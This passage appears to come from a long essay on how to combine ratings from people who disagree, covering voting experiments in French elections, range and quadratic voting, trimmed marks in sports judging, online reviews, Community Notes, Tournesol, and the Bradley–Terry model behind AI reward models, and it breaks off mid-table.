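All of these rules limit extreme ratings whatever the reason for them, so they can also override a minority with much at stake. Suppose 100 residents score two plans for a hospital from 0 to 9. Twenty residents depend on the hospital and give 9 to keeping it open and 0 to closing it. The other 80 would save a little tax if it closed, and they give 5 to closing it and 4 to keeping it open.

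| Rule | Keep open | Close | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0 | 4.0 | Open |
| Mean without the top and bottom 10% | 4.6 | 4.4 | Open |
| Mean without the top and bottom 20% | 4.0 | 5.0 | Closed |
| Median | 4.0 | 5.0 | Closed |
| Regularized median, L = 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Closed |
| Robustified mean, L = 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Open |

*On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment"* uses the same scores to argue for the mean, under which the minority's choice wins once the minority exceeds 10% of voters. Under the median, the majority's choice wins however much the minority stands to lose. The median would also have given the three friends pepperoni if they scored it 9, 9 and 0 and mushroom 8, 8 and 9. The critics accept that an organiser may ignore outlying marks from figure-skating judges, who might be corrupt, but object to treating citizens the same way.

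On this scale, 100 raters are enough to make the robustified mean equal the ordinary mean, so it keeps the hospital open. For the same reason, a contractor who wants the hospital's business could win just as easily with 20 fake accounts. The median would stop the contractor, but the same calculation closes the hospital to the people who need it.

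## Voting experiments and simulations

How often a few raters decide a total depends on how people fill in their ballots. According to the theorems, strategic voters in a large election will use only the two ends of a scale. Since 2002, French researchers have tested approval and rating ballots by inviting voters in presidential elections to vote again under another rule after casting their official ballot.

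### Whether voters exaggerate

Balinski and Laraki (2011), in *Election by Majority Judgment*, report a trial of majority judgment, their method of electing the candidate with the highest median grade. It took place in three precincts of Orsay, a suburb of Paris, during the first round of the French presidential election on 22 April 2007. Of the 2,360 people who voted officially, 1,752 also filled in the experimental ballot, and 1,733 of those ballots were valid. Voters graded each of the twelve candidates on a six-grade scale from "excellent" to "to reject", and a blank counted as "to reject".

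Few of the voters exaggerated in the way the theorems describe. Only 3% of ballots contained fewer than three different grades, so at most 3% used only the top and bottom grades. Almost half the voters rated no candidate excellent, and a third gave their highest grade to more than one candidate.

A trial with sums had a similar result, even though sums give voters more reason to exaggerate than majority judgment does. On the same day, Antoinette Baujard and Herrade Igersheim asked voters in six other precincts to give each candidate 0, 1 or 2, and told them that the highest total would win. The average ballot among 2,836 participants had 1.7 twos, 2.7 ones and 7.6 zeros. Participants gave more ones than twos, although a strategic voter in a large election has no reason to give a 1.

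Neither ballot could elect anyone, though, and the official ballots from Orsay suggest that people vote differently when the result counts. Judging by the grades, six minor candidates of the left and the greens should have received about 14% of the official vote there, but they received 7.5%. Balinski and Laraki attribute the gap to tactical voting. In 2002 a divided left had let Jean-Marie Le Pen, of the far right, into the run-off, and few on the left wanted to risk that again. In a national poll on election day, 31% of those who voted for the Socialist Ségolène Royal gave tactics as their main reason. Some of the gap may also come from the quarter of voters who skipped the experiment. The trials show that ordinary voters can give nuanced grades to a dozen candidates, but not that they would keep doing so if the grades chose a president.

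### How the winner changed with the rule

Royal led the official vote in the three precincts, ahead of Nicolas Sarkozy on the right and the centrist François Bayrou. Bayrou ranked first on the grades, followed by Royal and then Sarkozy. The means in the table are calculated with "excellent" as 5 and "to reject" as 0.

| | Excellent | Very good | Good | Acceptable | Poor | To reject | Mean | Official vote |
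|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayrou | 13.6% | 30.7% | 25.1% | 14.8% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 3.0 | 25.5% |
| Royal | 16.7% | 22.7% | 19.1% | 16.8% | 12.2% | 12.6% | 2.8 | 29.9% |
| Sarkozy | 19.1% | 19.8% | 14.3% | 11.5% | 7.1% | 28.2% | 2.5 | 29.0% |
| Le Pen | 3.0% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 74.4% | 0.7 | 5.9% |

The top three candidates, Bayrou, Royal and Sarkozy, all have a median of "good". Bayrou wins the tie-break because more voters placed him above "good" than below it, while the opposite is true of the other two. He also has the highest mean and beats every rival head-to-head. Sarkozy has the most "excellent" grades, but many more voters rejected him than rejected Bayrou or Royal. Le Pen came fourth of twelve in the official vote and last by majority judgment.

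Voters in Orsay favored Bayrou more than French voters as a whole did, so Balinski and Laraki selected 501 ballots whose first choices matched the national vote. They drew 10,000 random samples of 201 ballots from these and applied several voting rules to each sample. The table gives the share of samples each candidate won and leaves out ties and cycles.

| Rule | Royal | Bayrou | Sarkozy |
|---|---|---|---|
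| Most first choices | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Two rounds, as in France | 11% | 1% | 82% |
| Approval, if voters approve of "very good" or better | 5% | 7% | 79% |
| Majority judgment | 6% | 43% | 51% |
| Winner of every head-to-head contest | 1% | 83% | 10% |
| Sum of grades, 5 to 0 | 1% | 95% | 2% |
| Approval, if voters approve of "good" or better | <1% | 95% | <1% |

The result depends heavily on the voting rule and on what "approve" means. Adding grades almost always elects the centrist, which Balinski and Laraki consider a fault because it would push every candidate towards the middle. That is a political judgement, and someone who wants the candidate with the broadest support could see the same result as an advantage. The 501 ballots match France as a whole only in their first choices, so Sarkozy's voters in a Paris suburb may have given Bayrou higher grades than Sarkozy's voters elsewhere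 would have.

The researchers used the same ballots to simulate exaggeration. They had 30% of the voters who graded the runner-up above the winner exaggerate as much as possible, while everyone else stayed honest. In samples from all the Orsay ballots, this overturned the result 92% of the time when grades were added and 38% of the time under majority judgment. In samples from the 501 ballots, the figures were almost 100% and 64%.

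Balinski and Laraki conclude that their method resists manipulation best. It clearly resisted better than the sum, but on the full set of ballots it did worse than approval voting that counted "very good" or higher as approval. Exaggerators succeeded against this form of approval voting 25% of the time on the full set and 93% of the time on the 501 ballots. The test assumes that only the losing side exaggerates, which is the worst case for a sum.

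### Who gains when voters score candidates

A larger team, Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2014), repeated the exercise with summed ratings during the 2012 election. Their paper, *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, uses "evaluative voting" as another name for range voting. At five polling stations, 2,340 of 4,319 voters took part. Each filled in an approval ballot and a second ballot, which had the scale 0, 1, 2 in Saint-Étienne, −1, 0, 1 in Louvigny and 0 to 20 in Strasbourg.

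Supporters of the left were more eager to take part, so the researchers used the 1,294 ballots on which people had also reported their official vote and weighted them to match the national result. Of these voters, 41% had chosen the Socialist François Hollande, against 29% nationally, so each Hollande voter's ballot counted for less. The method assumes that, for example, Le Pen voters who took part resemble those who did not.

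| | Official share | Official rank | Approval | 0, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 28.6% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarkozy | 27.2% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Marine Le Pen | 17.9% | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Mélenchon (left) | 11.1% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bayrou | 9.1% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Joly (green) | 2.3% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Hollande won under every rule, while the most polarizing of the other candidates lost ground. About half the voters gave Sarkozy and Le Pen low grades, and few gave them middling ones. Le Pen won approval from 12% of the people who had voted for someone else, Sarkozy from 19% and Bayrou from 33%.

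In this election, adding scores reduced the advantage of a passionate minority, contrary to what critics of adding might fear. Le Pen had many devoted supporters who could give her top scores, but she had even more determined opponents, and the two groups offset each other. Adding could still give a minority too much influence if it loves a candidate whom nobody strongly dislikes, but neither Sarkozy nor Le Pen was such a candidate.

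The comparison also assumes that candidates would campaign the same way under each voting rule. A candidate who needs only a fifth of the vote to reach a run-off can offend everyone else and still advance, but would probably campaign differently if those voters' zero ratings counted.

### How labels and length change the scores

The scales 0, 1, 2 and −1, 0, 1 are mathematically equivalent when everyone scores every candidate, because adding one point to each score on the second gives the first. Voters still used them differently. In *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017) added one point to each −1, 0, 1 score in the 2012 data and found an average of 0.56 on the 0, 1, 2 scale and 0.82, or 46% higher, on the adjusted scale.

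Part of the increase came from how blanks were counted. A blank counted as 0, which is the middle grade on the scale from −1 to 1 but the bottom grade on the other scale, so leaving a candidate blank did less harm on the scale from −1 to 1. But voters also changed how they graded candidates they approved of. On the scale with a negative grade, 73% of voters gave the top grade to everyone they approved of. On the other scale, 53% gave at least one such candidate the middle grade. Voters seem to have felt that a candidate they approved of deserved a positive number, and 1 is the only positive grade on the scale from −1 to 1.

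The change hardly affected grades for Sarkozy and Le Pen, because voters who disliked them readily gave them −1. Little-known candidates gained most, and three of them overtook Le Pen, who fell from fifth place to eighth. The top grade would have had to count at least 7.5 points instead of 1 to put her back above them. Hillinger's preferred scale of −1, 0 and 1 therefore limits the influence of extreme raters but helps little-known candidates.

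The length of the scale mattered less. When the researchers sorted the scores from 0 to 20 into three equal bands, they found no significant difference from the scores on the 0, 1, 2 scale. The longer scale did produce more contradictions, which may have been mistakes. On 8.9% of ballots in Strasbourg, the voter ranked two candidates in opposite orders by approval and by score, compared with 3.8% in Saint-Étienne.

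The question that raters are asked also affects the result. In a March 2007 poll cited by Balinski and Laraki, 60% of respondents said Bayrou would make a good president and 49% said the same of Royal. When asked whom they personally wanted to win, 36% chose Royal and 33% chose Bayrou. An organiser who adds up ratings has to choose between such questions before voting starts.

Researchers ran further rounds in 2017 and 2022. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) used the 2017 round to study negative grades and scale length again, and confirmed that negative grades have an effect.

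### Simulated elections and Bayesian regret

A simulation can show whether the right candidate won because its programmer chooses the voters' utilities, which nobody can observe in a field experiment. The programmer generates voters and candidates, turns the utilities into honest or strategic ballots, and applies a voting rule. Regret is the total utility of the best candidate minus that of the winner, and a rule's Bayesian regret is its average regret over many random elections. If the scores in Brams's election were true utilities, for example, majority rule would elect B and have a regret of one point.

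Warren Smith, who campaigns for range voting, has done much of this work. He reports that range voting had the lowest regret under all 720 combinations of assumptions he tried in his 1999 and 2000 simulations. In the political versions, voters and candidates had positions on several issues. To get a candidate's utility for a voter, Smith multiplied the voter's position on each issue by the candidate's and added the products, so voters with strong positions had more at stake.

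Generating utilities differently can change the ranking of the rules. *Best voting systems in D-dimensional politics models* (Smith, 2008) assumes that a voter's utility for a candidate falls with the distance between them. It proves that if a very large number of honest voters form a perfectly round cloud, the candidate nearest the centre beats every other candidate head-to-head and also gives the highest total utility. A rule that elects the head-to-head winner then has no regret, while range voting sometimes elects a candidate with lower total utility.

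Three voters on a line are enough to show how range voting goes wrong. Suppose A stands at 0.1, B at −0.2 and C at −3, and each voter loses one point of utility per unit of distance. In such models, honest range voters rescale their utilities so that their worst candidate gets 0 and their best gets 1.

| Voter's position | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
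| 0 | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Total | 2.75 | 2.87 | 0 |

B wins, even though A is closer to the voters overall and two of the three prefer A. The first and third voters are each 0.3 units closer to one of A and B than to the other. But even her worst candidate is fairly close to the first voter, so rescaling shrinks her preference only a little, from 0.3 points to 0.25, while it cuts the third voter's from 0.3 to 0.10.

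Smith argues that his theorem depends on the cloud being perfectly round. If it is even slightly stretched, range voting has less regret for some choices of candidates and utilities. He adds that range voting is usually only slightly worse in the round case, and tends to do better once some voters are strategic. In another of his models, voters and candidates answer yes or no on a list of issues, a voter's utility for a candidate is the number of answers they share, and there is a candidate for every possible combination of answers. Range voting then always elects the best candidate if voters are honest, because every voter has one candidate who agrees with them on everything and one who agrees on nothing, so rescaling changes every voter's utilities in the same way.

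His simulations generally favour the mean over the median. He found an exception, which he calls contrived, where honest opinions are tightly bunched and only one side exaggerates. Suppose 90 voters give B 6 and A 5, while ten give A 6 and B 5. B should win by 590 to 510. If the ten instead give A 10 and B 0, A wins on the total by 550 to 540, and the regret is 80 points. B still wins on the median, by 6 to 5. But if a tenth of each side exaggerates, B wins under both rules. The case for the median therefore depends on exaggeration being one-sided, which it might well be if one party is better organised.

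These results come from a campaigner for range voting, though he has also published a theorem that counts against it. A more basic problem is that the measure favours range voting from the start, because regret adds up utilities across people and range voting adds up scores that are rescaled utilities. Running more simulations would not give someone who doubts that one voter's unit of utility equals another's a reason to accept the measure.

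### Quadratic voting

Under range voting, a stronger claim costs the voter nothing. Quadratic voting makes it expensive. In one version, each voter gets a budget of credits to spend over several issues, and casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. A voter with 100 credits and four issues might be in any of these positions:

| What the voter has at stake on the four issues | Best use of 100 credits | Cost |
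|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 4, 2 | 8, 4, 4 and 2 votes | 64 + 16 + 16 + 4 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 votes on each | 25 + 25 + 25 + 25 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 votes on the first | 100 |

Each additional vote on an issue costs about twice the number of votes the voter has already cast on it, so she gets the most from her credits by voting in proportion to her stakes. If each vote cost one credit, she would do best to put all 100 credits on a single issue. A voter with one cause would then have four times as much influence on it as someone who spread the budget evenly across four issues. Quadratic pricing reduces this to twice as much.

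The calculation assumes that voters think every extra vote, on any issue, is equally likely to change the result. Casella and Sanchez (2020) present a version of the calculation in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* but say this assumption is unlikely to hold in general. Voters can also get around the price of votes by using fake accounts. One person with 25 credits in each of four accounts could cast 20 votes on an issue, while an honest voter with 100 credits in one account could cast only ten.

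A budget of credits also doesn't show who has more at stake overall. A voter whose stakes were 80, 40, 40 and 20 would vote exactly like the first voter in the table. In the original version, people pay with money, which lets them show how much the whole vote matters to them but also gives the rich more influence.

### A test on four California propositions

In May 2016, Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four proposals then being prepared for the state ballot, on bilingual teaching, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Each person voted for or against each proposal and divided 100 points among the four by importance. A random half then used a simple form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 or one with a weight of 2. The other half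 used storable votes, with one ordinary vote on each proposal and one bonus vote to add to any of them. To give the votes some consequence, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposal that passed.

Both methods produced the same four results as majority voting. The result on the immigration proposal came closest to changing. Among the quadratic voters, the proposal lost by 136 to 130 on a simple count and by 124.6 to 124.4 with the weights applied. In the storable-votes group, supporters assigned it 4,340 points and opponents 3,468, but it still lost.

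Four results provide little evidence about a voting rule, so the researchers drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each group's answers. They measured each rule on a scale where a coin toss scores 0% and the outcomes supported by the most points score 100%. The figures are averages over four assumptions about how people use their votes, including that they vote as they did in the survey.

| | Elections with at least one minority win | Score | Majority voting's score in the same group |
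|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting | 30% | 98% | 94% |
| Storable votes | 35% | 85% | 71% |

The scores improved, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Minority wins were sometimes mistakes. When the simulated electorates used votes people had actually cast, 36% of the quadratic elections with a minority win and 28% of the storable-votes elections with one had a lower total of points than majority voting would have given.

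People also concentrated their votes more than they should have under the theory. Based on the points they had assigned, 24% should have chosen the single heavy vote, but 40% did. This is some evidence that a rising price does not stop voters from overstating one cause, although a choice among four options in an online survey may not predict how they would vote with a full budget and a real law at stake.

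The points also have a limit, because each respondent had only 100 to give. A respondent whose family might be deported under the immigration proposal could give it the same maximum as someone with a passing interest in the subject.

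## Extreme raters in rating systems now in use

Most ballots in these trials could not elect anyone, but sports marks, shop reviews and social media ratings have consequences, and people who want to influence them have had years to learn how. Sports federations, review sites, the social network X and the volunteer platform Tournesol each combine ratings by a different rule, and each attracts a different kind of extreme rater.

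### Trimmed marks in sport

Many judged sports use a trimmed mean that leaves out the highest and lowest marks. In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow, and each judge gives the run a whole number from 0 to 100. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, reproduce the marks for one run: 60, 58, 56, 53, 60 and 42. The organisers dropped the 42 and the first judge's 60, then averaged the rest to get 56.75. The dropped 60 still helped the skier, because the result would have been 55.5 if the first judge had given 55.

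A judge who wants to help a compatriot therefore still has a reason to be generous. But a generous judge also risks their reputation, because the results sheet shows everyone which marks the organisers deleted. We can't tell from theory alone which motive is stronger. In two laboratory experiments that Krumer and colleagues cite, people reported more honestly under the median than under the mean, or at least lied by less as the trimming became heavier. But those volunteers were dividing budgets for small sums of money, so judges may behave differently.

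Freeski offers a test with professional judges, five of whom marked each run until the 2018–19 season, with every mark counting. Since then, six or occasionally seven judges have marked each run, and the organisers drop the highest and lowest marks. Researchers collected 29,383 marks for 5,305 runs and compared each judge's marks for compatriots with the other judges' marks for the same runs, allowing for how lenient each judge usually was.

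| | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average bonus for a compatriot | 0.365 points | 0.125 points |
| Men's runs where the compatriot gave the highest mark | 28.1% (20% by chance) | 19.4% (16.7% by chance) |
| Women's runs where the compatriot gave the highest mark | 27.9% (20% by chance) | 21.2% (16.7% by chance) |

The bonus fell by 0.24 points after the change, but that fall is not statistically significant, even though the bonus itself was significant before the change and not afterwards. In the men's finals the bonus had a statistically significant fall, from 0.64 to 0.11, while in the women's finals it hardly changed.

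The extra judge may explain part of the fall in the measured bonus, but Krumer and colleagues calculate that a sixth judge could shrink it by a fifth at most, even if that judge always copied the compatriot. The bonus shrank by two thirds. The federation also introduced an automatic alert for outlying marks a season later, but this seems a less likely cause because judges' marks for the same run didn't move closer together. The study covers only freeski, so it lacks a comparison with snowboard halfpipe, which has always trimmed its marks. Trimming probably made these judges somewhat fairer, but one rule change in one sport can't establish this firmly.

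### Why trimming does not stop a bloc

Trimming works best against a judge who acts alone. Suppose all nine judges on a panel think skater A deserves 80 and skater B deserves 82, but some of them agree to give A 90.

| Judges in the bloc | Trimmed mean for A | Median for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 81.4 | 80 |
| 3 | 82.9 | 80 |
| 4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| 5 | 85.7 | 90 |

The organisers drop the first 90 but must count the second, and three judges are enough to make A the winner. The median doesn't move until the bloc has a majority, when it jumps to the bloc's score.

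Figure skating has used both majority rule and a trimmed mean. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, explains that before 2002 the sport ranked skaters by majority rule. A skater whom five of nine judges put first won even if the other four put her last. At the 2002 Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to put a Russian pair first, although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge said her federation had pressed her to trade her vote for help in the ice dancing, then retracted the claim. The International Skating Union later switched to a trimmed mean. Under this system, five judges can no longer ignore the other four completely, but a smaller bloc can now decide a close contest.

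Zitzewitz's data from 2000 to 2002 suggest that when a skater has a compatriot on the panel, most of the resulting advantage comes from the other judges. Skaters got higher marks from both the compatriot and the other judges than they got when their country had no judge. The compatriot's bonus was about three times as large as any other judge's, but a typical panel had about seven other judges. Together they contributed 70–75% of the total advantage, so most of it would have remained if the compatriot's mark had been dropped.

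Zitzewitz interprets this as vote trading. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 contributions to the subject. The better studies consistently find that judges favour compatriots, by 13% to 50% of the standard deviation of the judges' marks for the same performance. But Braeunig concludes that there is no clear evidence of vote trading. Other judges may follow the compatriot judge because they don't want to stand out.

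One of Zitzewitz's results is hard to explain as judges conforming to one another. In data from 2003 to 2009, a compatriot on the skater's own panel raised the judged part of the score by 0.39 points, and a compatriot judging a different discipline at the same event raised it by 0.09. A judge in the men's event has no reason to conform to a judge on the ice dance panel, but might owe that judge a favour. Vote trading therefore seems likely, but it is not proved, because the effect is small and the evidence is indirect.

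Ski jumping judges also favour their compatriots, but the other four judges seem to cancel the advantage by marking the athlete down slightly, according to Zitzewitz (2014) in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*. He attributes the contrast with skating partly to who picks the judges. Ski jumping's international federation chose the least biased candidates for events like the Olympics, while skating's national federations chose the most biased. Later research has made the contrast less certain. Braeunig describes one study in which ski jumping judges reinforced a colleague's favouritism when no spectators were present, and another study's argument that home advantage explains much of the earlier pattern.

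Trimming may encourage judges to form blocs, because a judge whose lone extreme mark won't count needs allies to sway the result. Zitzewitz (2006) raised the possibility that heavy trimming had helped vote trading in skating, though Braeunig notes that the cause remains unclear.

After the 2002 scandal, the ISU also stopped publishing which judge gave which mark, so that a judge could break a corrupt bargain without being caught. This also prevented outsiders from spotting biased judges. The advantage of having a compatriot on the panel grew by about 20%, although the ISU wanted to reduce it and larger panels should have done so. The increase was not statistically significant. The ISU also discarded some judges' marks at random before trimming, for example three out of twelve. This made a bloc of judges less sure of success, but it added luck to the results. At the 2006 World Championships,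 the random discarding swapped the silver and bronze medallists in the pairs.

The ISU ended anonymity before the 2016–17 season, which made it possible to hold individual judges to account again. Dumoulin and Mercier mention in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges* that the ISU suspended two Chinese judges over suspected favouritism at the 2018 Olympics.

A single judge can still matter when the result is close. In the free dance at the 2026 Olympics, the French judge put a French couple nearly eight points ahead of the American favourites. Newsday (2026) reports that the Americans would have won gold without her marks. They lost by just over a point (Michigan Public, *USA's Madison Chock and Evan Bates win ice dance silver*, 2026). Skating's rule trims the marks for each jump, spin or other part of the programme separately before adding them up. A judge who is a little generous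 throughout may rarely give the highest mark for any one part, so her marks can escape trimming. If seven marks count for each part and hers are always among them, a gap of eight points moves the final margin by about 1.1.

The ISU said that a range of marks was normal and that it had full confidence in the scores. The marks alone can't prove it wrong. Zitzewitz admits the same limit in his own data, which show that skaters do better with a compatriot on the panel but not which marks are more correct. He could rule out that the skaters simply perform better, because the parts of the score that follow a formula, such as the difficulty of the programme and deductions for falls, don't change when a compatriot is judging. Foreign judges might still undervalue a national style and the compatriot might correct this, though Zitzewitz thinks taste explains little of the effect, since the effect also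 appears in marks for technical details. Without a true score, showing that a rule changes the results doesn't show that it improves them. For example, the smaller bonus in freeski could mean that judges stopped inflating marks or that they stopped reporting honest disagreements.

### Online reviews

Unlike a fixed panel of sports judges who mark every athlete, customers choose whether to review a product, so extreme ratings can dominate even when every reviewer is honest. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, gathered more than 280 million reviews from 25 large platforms. On most of them, most reviews were near the ends of the scale. Using comparisons between platforms, experiments and surveys, the researchers found that an important cause is that people with extreme opinions are more likely to post a review. Reviews are also more polarised on platforms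 where customers review only a few of the things they buy.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a thousand customers buy a kettle, and 20% of those with an extreme opinion review it, compared with 5% of the rest.

| Stars | Customers who hold this opinion | Share who write a review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| 2 | 160 | 5% | 8 |
| 3 | 320 | 5% | 16 |
| 4 | 280 | 5% | 14 |
| 5 | 200 | 20% | 40 |
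| Total | 1,000 | | 86 |
| Mean | 3.4 | | 3.8 |
| Median | 3 | | 4 |

Only 24% of the shop's customers have an extreme opinion, but 56% of its reviews are extreme. Every review is honest, yet the mean and median are both too high. Trimming increases the error, because dropping the eight lowest and eight highest ratings removes every one-star review and raises the mean to 4.0. Robust rules limit how much a rater can change the result by giving an unusual rating, but the error here comes from customers who gave no rating.

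If the shop knew how likely each kind of customer was to write a review, it could count each review from the middle of the scale four times and recover the right average. To find that out, it would have to ask customers who hadn't planned to write anything. Schoenmueller and colleagues found that this selection makes reviews less informative. According to Columbia Business School's account of the study, they advise giving more weight to the number of reviews a product has than to its rating, because the number seems to reflect customers' preferences better.

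Organised campaigns exploit the same gap. In review bombing, many people post low ratings together, often to protest about something other than the product. Thirty-five one-star reviews would lower the kettle's mean rating from 3.8 to 3.0 and its median from 4 to 3. The campaigners would make up 29% of the reviewers, although their number would equal only 3.5% of the number of customers.

A shorter scale stops individual reviewers from exaggerating, but a large group of angry reviewers can still pull the score down. This happens on Steam, a computer games shop that asks players only whether they recommend a game. In 2019 Steam's owner, Valve, said its staff would investigate unusual bursts of reviews. If a burst had nothing to do with the game itself, Valve would leave all reviews from that period out of the score. It used the policy within weeks, when players attacked older Borderlands games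 because the next one was going on sale first at a rival shop. The policy removes the group's reviews from the score, but it also removes honest reviews from the same days. Valve also has to decide which complaints are relevant, and some players may well consider a publisher's treatment of its customers part of the product.

The film site IMDb gives some ratings more weight than others and keeps the details secret to make manipulation harder. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot check whether the adjusted scores are better.

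### Community Notes

Community Notes uses a rule designed for blocs of raters. Users of X, formerly Twitter, can attach a note to a post they find misleading, and other users rate the note. X shows the note to everybody only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The method behind this, matrix factorisation, became famous through a competition to predict how Netflix customers would rate films. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes how Community Notes adapts it to look for agreement between opposing groups. The model assumes that the rating user u gives to note n is roughly

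μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how friendly the user is towards notes in general, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term accounts for partisanship by multiplying the user's leaning, fᵤ, by the note's, fₙ. The product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm works from the ratings alone, finding the values that best reproduce them, and users who tend to approve of the same notes end up with similar leanings. Whether X shows a note depends mainly on iₙ.

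In a simplified example, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The baseline is 0.5, all users are equally friendly, and users have a leaning of 1 on one side and −1 on the other. A hundred people rate each note, 90 from one side and 10 from the other.

| | Approval among the 90 | Approval among the 10 | Overall approval | Helpfulness (iₙ) | Leaning (fₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |
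| Second note | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.3 | 0 |

The first note has more support overall, but its leaning accounts for all of it. A user on the larger side should give it 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and a user on the smaller side 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The actual ratings match these values, so nothing is left over for helpfulness to explain. The second note's support can't come from partisanship because both sides like it equally. In this simple case, iₙ is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the baseline, however many people each side has, so another thousand partisans on the larger side would not raise the first note's iₙ.

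This makes numbers less useful to a bloc but gives each rater on the smaller side much more influence. Suppose ten saboteurs want to hide the second note and have built up a record of voting with the smaller side. If they all rate it unhelpful, approval on that side drops from 80% to 40% and iₙ falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If they had posed as members of the larger side, iₙ would have fallen only to 0.26. Overall approval drops to 73% either way. An extreme rater here gains influence by choosing which side to appear to be on, rather than by choosing an extreme number as in an ordinary average.

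The algorithm infers a user's leanings from their other ratings, so faking a leaning takes some effort. It also removes users whose ratings keep disagreeing with the final decisions about notes. A saboteur therefore has to rate most notes sensibly and save the dishonest ratings for the few that matter. *Gaming Consensus* lists some of the further protections X has added. X looks for cliques of users who rate together, tries to predict whether a note's status will flip, and can hold back a provisionally helpful note while more ratings come in.

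*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tests the published algorithm on simulated ratings. Honest users rate according to a note's helpfulness, their own friendliness and their leaning, while a minority of bad users deliberately mark down helpful notes. The paper concludes that the algorithm is vulnerable to both bias and manipulation. Its failures can't be blamed on a poor model of honest people, because the simulated honest users behave exactly as the algorithm assumes. On X, however, saboteurs also have to get past the clique detection and the other additions.

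Even without sabotage, the rule can favour a false note over a correct one, because it measures agreement between the two sides rather than accuracy. A correct note that embarrasses one side might get 100% approval from that side's opponents and 30% from its supporters, which gives it an iₙ of only 0.15. A false note that both sides believe would score higher. The rule is also slow, because the algorithm needs ratings from both sides and notes may be held back for more ratings. The post may have reached most of its readers by then. An organiser who wants to avoid publishing one side's propaganda may accept these drawbacks, but they make the rule less suitable for correcting a rumour quickly.

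### Tournesol

Tournesol asks volunteers which of two YouTube videos should be recommended more. Its first algorithm, described in *Tournesol* (2021), estimated a personal score for each video a contributor had compared, together with a global score for each video. It fitted the scores to everyone's comparisons while keeping personal scores close to the global ones.

Since September 2023, Tournesol has used a pipeline called Solidago, which separates the work into six steps. In outline, the steps in *Solidago* (2022) are:

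1. Give each user a trust score, based on prior evidence that the account belongs to a real person and on other users who vouch for it.
2. Turn trust into voting rights, which set how much the user counts for each video.
3. Estimate each user's personal scores from their comparisons.
4. Put the users' scores on a common scale, as Mehestan does.
5. Combine the scores by a rule that limits how far one user can move the result.
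6. Convert the results into numbers that are easy to read.

The first two steps are meant to stop people from using fake accounts to get round the limit. If a hundred fake accounts each had only a twentieth of a vote, they could move a video's score no further than five fully trusted users could. But a genuine newcomer whom nobody vouches for also has little influence.

According to a later version of the paper, more than 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, or about 19 comparisons per user. Since each comparison involves two videos, the average video had appeared in about eleven comparisons, by at most eleven people. Mehestan's guarantee required 968 raters per film even in the example with six films, so Tournesol is far from meeting the theorem's conditions.

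The evidence that the new pipeline gives better recommendations is thin. Several active users told the team that it interpreted their comparisons much better than before, but the team had not systematically asked for feedback, and satisfied users may be more likely to write in. The researchers also tested Solidago on artificial data, where they knew every video's true score and could measure how closely the results matched it as the share of trustworthy users changed. Nobody knows the true scores on the real platform, so the researchers can see how a rule change moves a video up or down the list but can't check whether the new ranking is more accurate.

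## Theorems on how reward models combine conflicting raters

Tournesol estimates separate scores for each user before combining them. Developers of reward models usually pool everyone's comparisons instead and fit a single score, or reward, to each output, as if one slightly inconsistent person had made every choice. When raters disagree, this fit amounts to a voting rule that theorists have identified.

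### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance that a rater prefers output x to output y:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))),

where r(x) and r(y) are the two rewards. Outputs with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If there are only two outputs and x wins 80 comparisons out of 100, x's reward is higher by ln(80/20) = 1.39, which gives a predicted win rate of exactly 80%. With more outputs, there may be no set of rewards that matches every win rate, in which case some predicted win rates will differ from the observed ones.

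Each comparison pulls the winner's reward up and the loser's down with a force equal to 1 minus the predicted chance of that result. The force cannot exceed 1, so a single choice has limited influence, as a single rating does under the median.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda score

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the same question. Answer C is a copy of answer B with one clumsy sentence, so everyone prefers B to C. Fifty-one raters prefer A to both B and C, and the other 49 prefer both to A. An answer's Borda score is its average win rate against the others.

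| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
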